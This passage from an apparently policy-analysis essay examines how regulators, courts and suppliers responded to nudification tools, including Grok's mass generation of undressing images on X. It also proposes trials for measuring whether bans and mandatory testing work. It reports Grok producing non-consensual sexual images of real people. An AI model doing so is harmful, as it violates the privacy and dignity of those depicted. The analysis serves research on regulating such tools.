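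Decisions have taken much longer. The Commission's case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, called it a test of whether Europe could enforce its existing rules. The Act requires X to identify and reduce the risks its service creates. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One classified the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". This is strong evidence against relying on a company's own risk assessment, because X had a duty to make one and left out the product that caused the trouble.

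Vergnolle concludes that Grok was either part of X or a related system, and that the reports should have covered it in either case. X might argue that Grok was a separate service. A regulator could prevent this dispute by deciding the scope itself, as financial supervisors do for test attacks on banks.

Ofcom planned to test X and Grok itself in February and March, using accounts and devices under its control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the wider inquiry found some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X immediately fixed the fault, which had little to do with Grok. On 14 October Ofcom dropped the child-protection part of the case, at least for now, to concentrate on illegal content, on which it has not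 announced a finding.

MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that Ofcom's investigation excludes xAI because the Online Safety Act has a gap for stand-alone chatbots. Similarly, AI Forensics wrote in January that the Digital Services Act didn't cover Grok's app and website.

A private lawsuit produced the first binding order. Jahangir (2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch centre for victims of online sexual abuse, sued because it thought regulators were too slow. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court prohibited xAI and X from generating or distributing images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could use it to make illegal images. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

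Offlimits (2026) argues that the order applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the people in photographs live. The companies told the court they had already fixed the problem. According to The Record, the judge accepted that X had done some work but found it unclear whether the changes were effective. When there are such doubts, the provider has to show that its safeguards work. The Delft team's data end one day after the judgment, so they can't show whether the order made a difference.

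Stanciuc (2026) reported for The Next Web that the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok.

### Nudification services on the first day of the ban

Most nudification services have no public feed to sample. On 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban took effect, Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz checked the ten most visited sites and could still open nine of them in both Germany and Italy. The sites received an estimated 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their 38 million visits worldwide.

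The pair tested ten sites with a synthetic photograph, and none rejected it because of its content. Eight began to undress the person in it without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The consent tick-box was therefore the main protection.

A first-day audit can't show whether the ban works. National authorities had not had time to investigate anyone or order a site to close. The traffic figures are from October, before the ban applied, and they include visits in which no one made a picture. The tenth site may have been unreachable for a reason unrelated to the ban.

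The audit shows that announcing the ban did not drive the largest services out of the EU market. Legislators had completed the law in July, so operators had more than four months to leave or prepare for the new penalties. Evidently, most either did not expect to be caught or thought a tick-box would be enough.

It is more useful as a baseline, because researchers could repeat the same checks after three, six and twelve months. They would need to follow both the original ten sites and the ten most popular at the time, because an operator can close one address and open another. If visits to the original ten fell by five million and visits to new sites rose by four million, the ban would have reduced traffic by one million visits.

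### After earlier bans, lawsuits and closures

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines two events in the spring of 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April. A week later, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes closed after a service provider dropped it.

The researchers followed activity on three other websites for 48 weeks. For each section devoted to sexual fakes, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site. They chose the weights so that activity in the mix matched activity in the fakes section before the events, then used the mix's later activity to estimate what would have happened without the events.

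None of the sections showed a statistically significant fall. On one site, the fakes section had 737 more posts a week and 111 more newly active contributors than its synthetic control. A section for AI-generated images on another site gained 103 posts a week, and a requests section on an anonymous message board gained about 3,300. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads there and found that 86.1% asked for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as classmates, colleagues and girlfriends.

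To check whether chance could explain the rises, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if that section had been the one affected. On the two named-user sites, no other section diverged as sharply from its control. The result for the message board is weaker because only ten sections were available for the comparison, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10. An outage had also taken the whole board offline until three days before the vote.

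Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret the rises mainly as displacement, but judging by their figures, something else seems to have contributed too. The closed forum had received about 49,000 posts over several years, an average of fewer than 200 a week. Even if everyone had moved to one of the other sites, that alone would probably not have produced 737 extra posts a week. AI tools were also improving quickly, which would have increased the number of fakes without affecting other kinds of pornography. A synthetic control made from those other kinds can't remove that effect. The rise on the first site had also begun in March, before the vote.

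The study still gives strong reason not to expect much from a new criminal offence or the loss of one website. It is weaker evidence about safeguards, because the Act doesn't require generators to have any. Even the Act's duty to remove images didn't apply until May 2026, months after the study ended. Other prohibitions have had similar results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on two 2018 American laws against sex trafficking, after which two large advertising sites shut down and offshore competitors gained advertisements and visitors within months.

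Action against individual operators has had clearer local effects. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudification sites in August 2024, and by June 2025 his office reported that ten were offline or no longer accessible in California. In Britain, Ofcom fined one operator £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check visitors' ages, and the operator blocked British users.

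Australia provides the closest evidence on a safety standard for generators. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a company whose nudification services received about 100,000 Australian visits a month, and threatened it with a civil penalty. The company withdrew the services from Australia in November, which shows that an enforceable standard can remove a product from a country within a few months. But the company left without making its product safer, and eSafety's figures don't show how many Australian users found another service or disguised their location.

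Displacement is unlikely to be complete, because convenience seems to create some of the demand. Grok's output rose 14-fold after users could edit images with a click and Musk had advertised the feature. Many of those users had probably never visited a nudification site. TechSpot reported that Grok produced 6,700 such images an hour in early January, while the other leading websites combined produced 79. Regular posters on a deepfake forum are likely to look for a replacement when it closes, but people who joined in a craze on X may not.

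### App stores, search engines and other suppliers

The Commission sent questions to Apple, Google and Meta on the first day of the ban. The questions don't require anyone to remove an app, and they are too recent to have had a measurable effect. But they can lead to a formal investigation, and these companies, unlike most nudification operators, have European offices and a lot to lose.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American research group, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could make people in photographs appear nude or nearly so. Apple removed 28 and Google suspended others. Both stores already prohibited such apps, so their ordinary reviews had missed dozens that a small outside team could find. A store can remove an app from search results on millions of phones in a day, but the developer may resubmit it as a harmless photo editor.

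Most of the young people who admitted making such images in Thorn's survey had got their apps from app stores, so removing the apps might deter teenagers more than it deters regular forum users, who can run an open-weight model at home. Removal would do little about websites, which depend on other suppliers. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that the sites they examined still relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google. At least two sites sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight family, and the platform behind one site was advertising on Meta.

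Losing one provider ended the deepfake forum within days, which shows how much power a supplier can have. The other forums then grew, so pressure on suppliers would have to cover many sites at once and continue as new ones appeared.

### Telling the causes apart

Publicity gave X a commercial reason to leave Grok's image feature alone, but also put pressure on it to restrict the feature. Musk's posts helped start the craze, and on 6 January X's head of product announced that the site had just had the highest engagement in its history. Three days later, amid worldwide outrage, X restricted the feature. By then France was investigating and the Commission had told X to preserve evidence, so we can't tell from the timing whether X acted out of embarrassment or fear of a penalty.

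Restrictions that apply only in certain places are better evidence that legal pressure matters. X's January announcement included further limits in jurisdictions "where such content is illegal", and xAI changed Grok in Minnesota after that state's ban took effect. Publicity is a poor explanation for these local changes because the news coverage wasn't limited to those places.

Duties to design a product safely are harder to credit with improvements. X already had a duty to assess and reduce risks before the scandal, and that duty did not prevent it. The EU's ban and Britain's offence for supplying nudification tools both came after the January improvement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama had better safeguards when no American or British law specifically required them, perhaps because their makers feared for their reputations or expected such laws. The Australian withdrawal is the best evidence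 for an enforceable standard, although the formal warning and the threatened fine may have mattered more than the standard's wording.

Mandatory testing has the least evidence behind it. No published account links any of X's January changes to a legally required test. The fault was obvious enough for ordinary users to find, so testing might have prevented the episode, but only if someone had the power to delay the launch.

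### A study that could separate them

Minnesota's law would make a good natural experiment because it took effect on 1 August and a court suspended it on 2 October. Researchers could have sent identical requests each week from Minnesota and neighbouring Wisconsin, using photographs that adults had donated for testing. For example, Grok might have refused 60% of the requests in both states in July and November, but 90% in Minnesota and 60% in Wisconsin in September. The law would then be the obvious explanation for the extra 30 points in Minnesota, since publicity and model improvements would have affected both states. If the court reinstates the law, researchers could still collect such data, but they would need the attorney general's agreement because the law has no exception for testing.

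That design measures the effect of a ban with large penalties. To measure the effect of compulsory testing alone, a regulator would have to require tests from only some providers, while keeping the same safety duties and maximum fines for all of them. Few regulators have enough testers to examine every provider in the first year, so a lottery would be a fair way to choose who goes first.

With 200 small providers, the regulator could form four groups of 50:

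| | Results stay confidential | Regulator publishes a safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| No compulsory test in the first year | Group A | Group B |
| Compulsory independent test | Group C | Group D |

The regulator would secretly test all 200 products at the start and end of the year, using the same methods, and base the ratings on the first tests. Comparing groups C and D with A and B would show the effect of compulsory testing, and comparing B and D with A and C would show the effect of publicity. If 60% of products still produced a forbidden image without compulsory testing and 40% did with it, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would be much less likely to show reliably whether testing and publicity work better together than separately.

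If the secret tests reveal a dangerous fault in a group A product, the regulator can't ethically withhold the finding for a year. It should report severe faults to the provider and record the product as having failed, even if the provider then repairs it. These reports would make group A safer than it would otherwise have been, but the recorded failures would preserve the comparison.

The lottery would show whether products became safer, but not whether people made fewer fakes overall, because a user refused by a group D product can switch to one in group A. Harmful output from group A would then rise, and the difference between the groups would exaggerate the benefit. To measure the total, researchers would have to compare countries that introduce the duty on different dates. They could track visits to all known nudification services, including new ones, and regularly survey teenagers anonymously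 about whether anyone has made a fake nude of them. The surveys would miss fakes that the teenagers don't know about, but they are one of the few measures that can include images made by a model on somebody's own computer.
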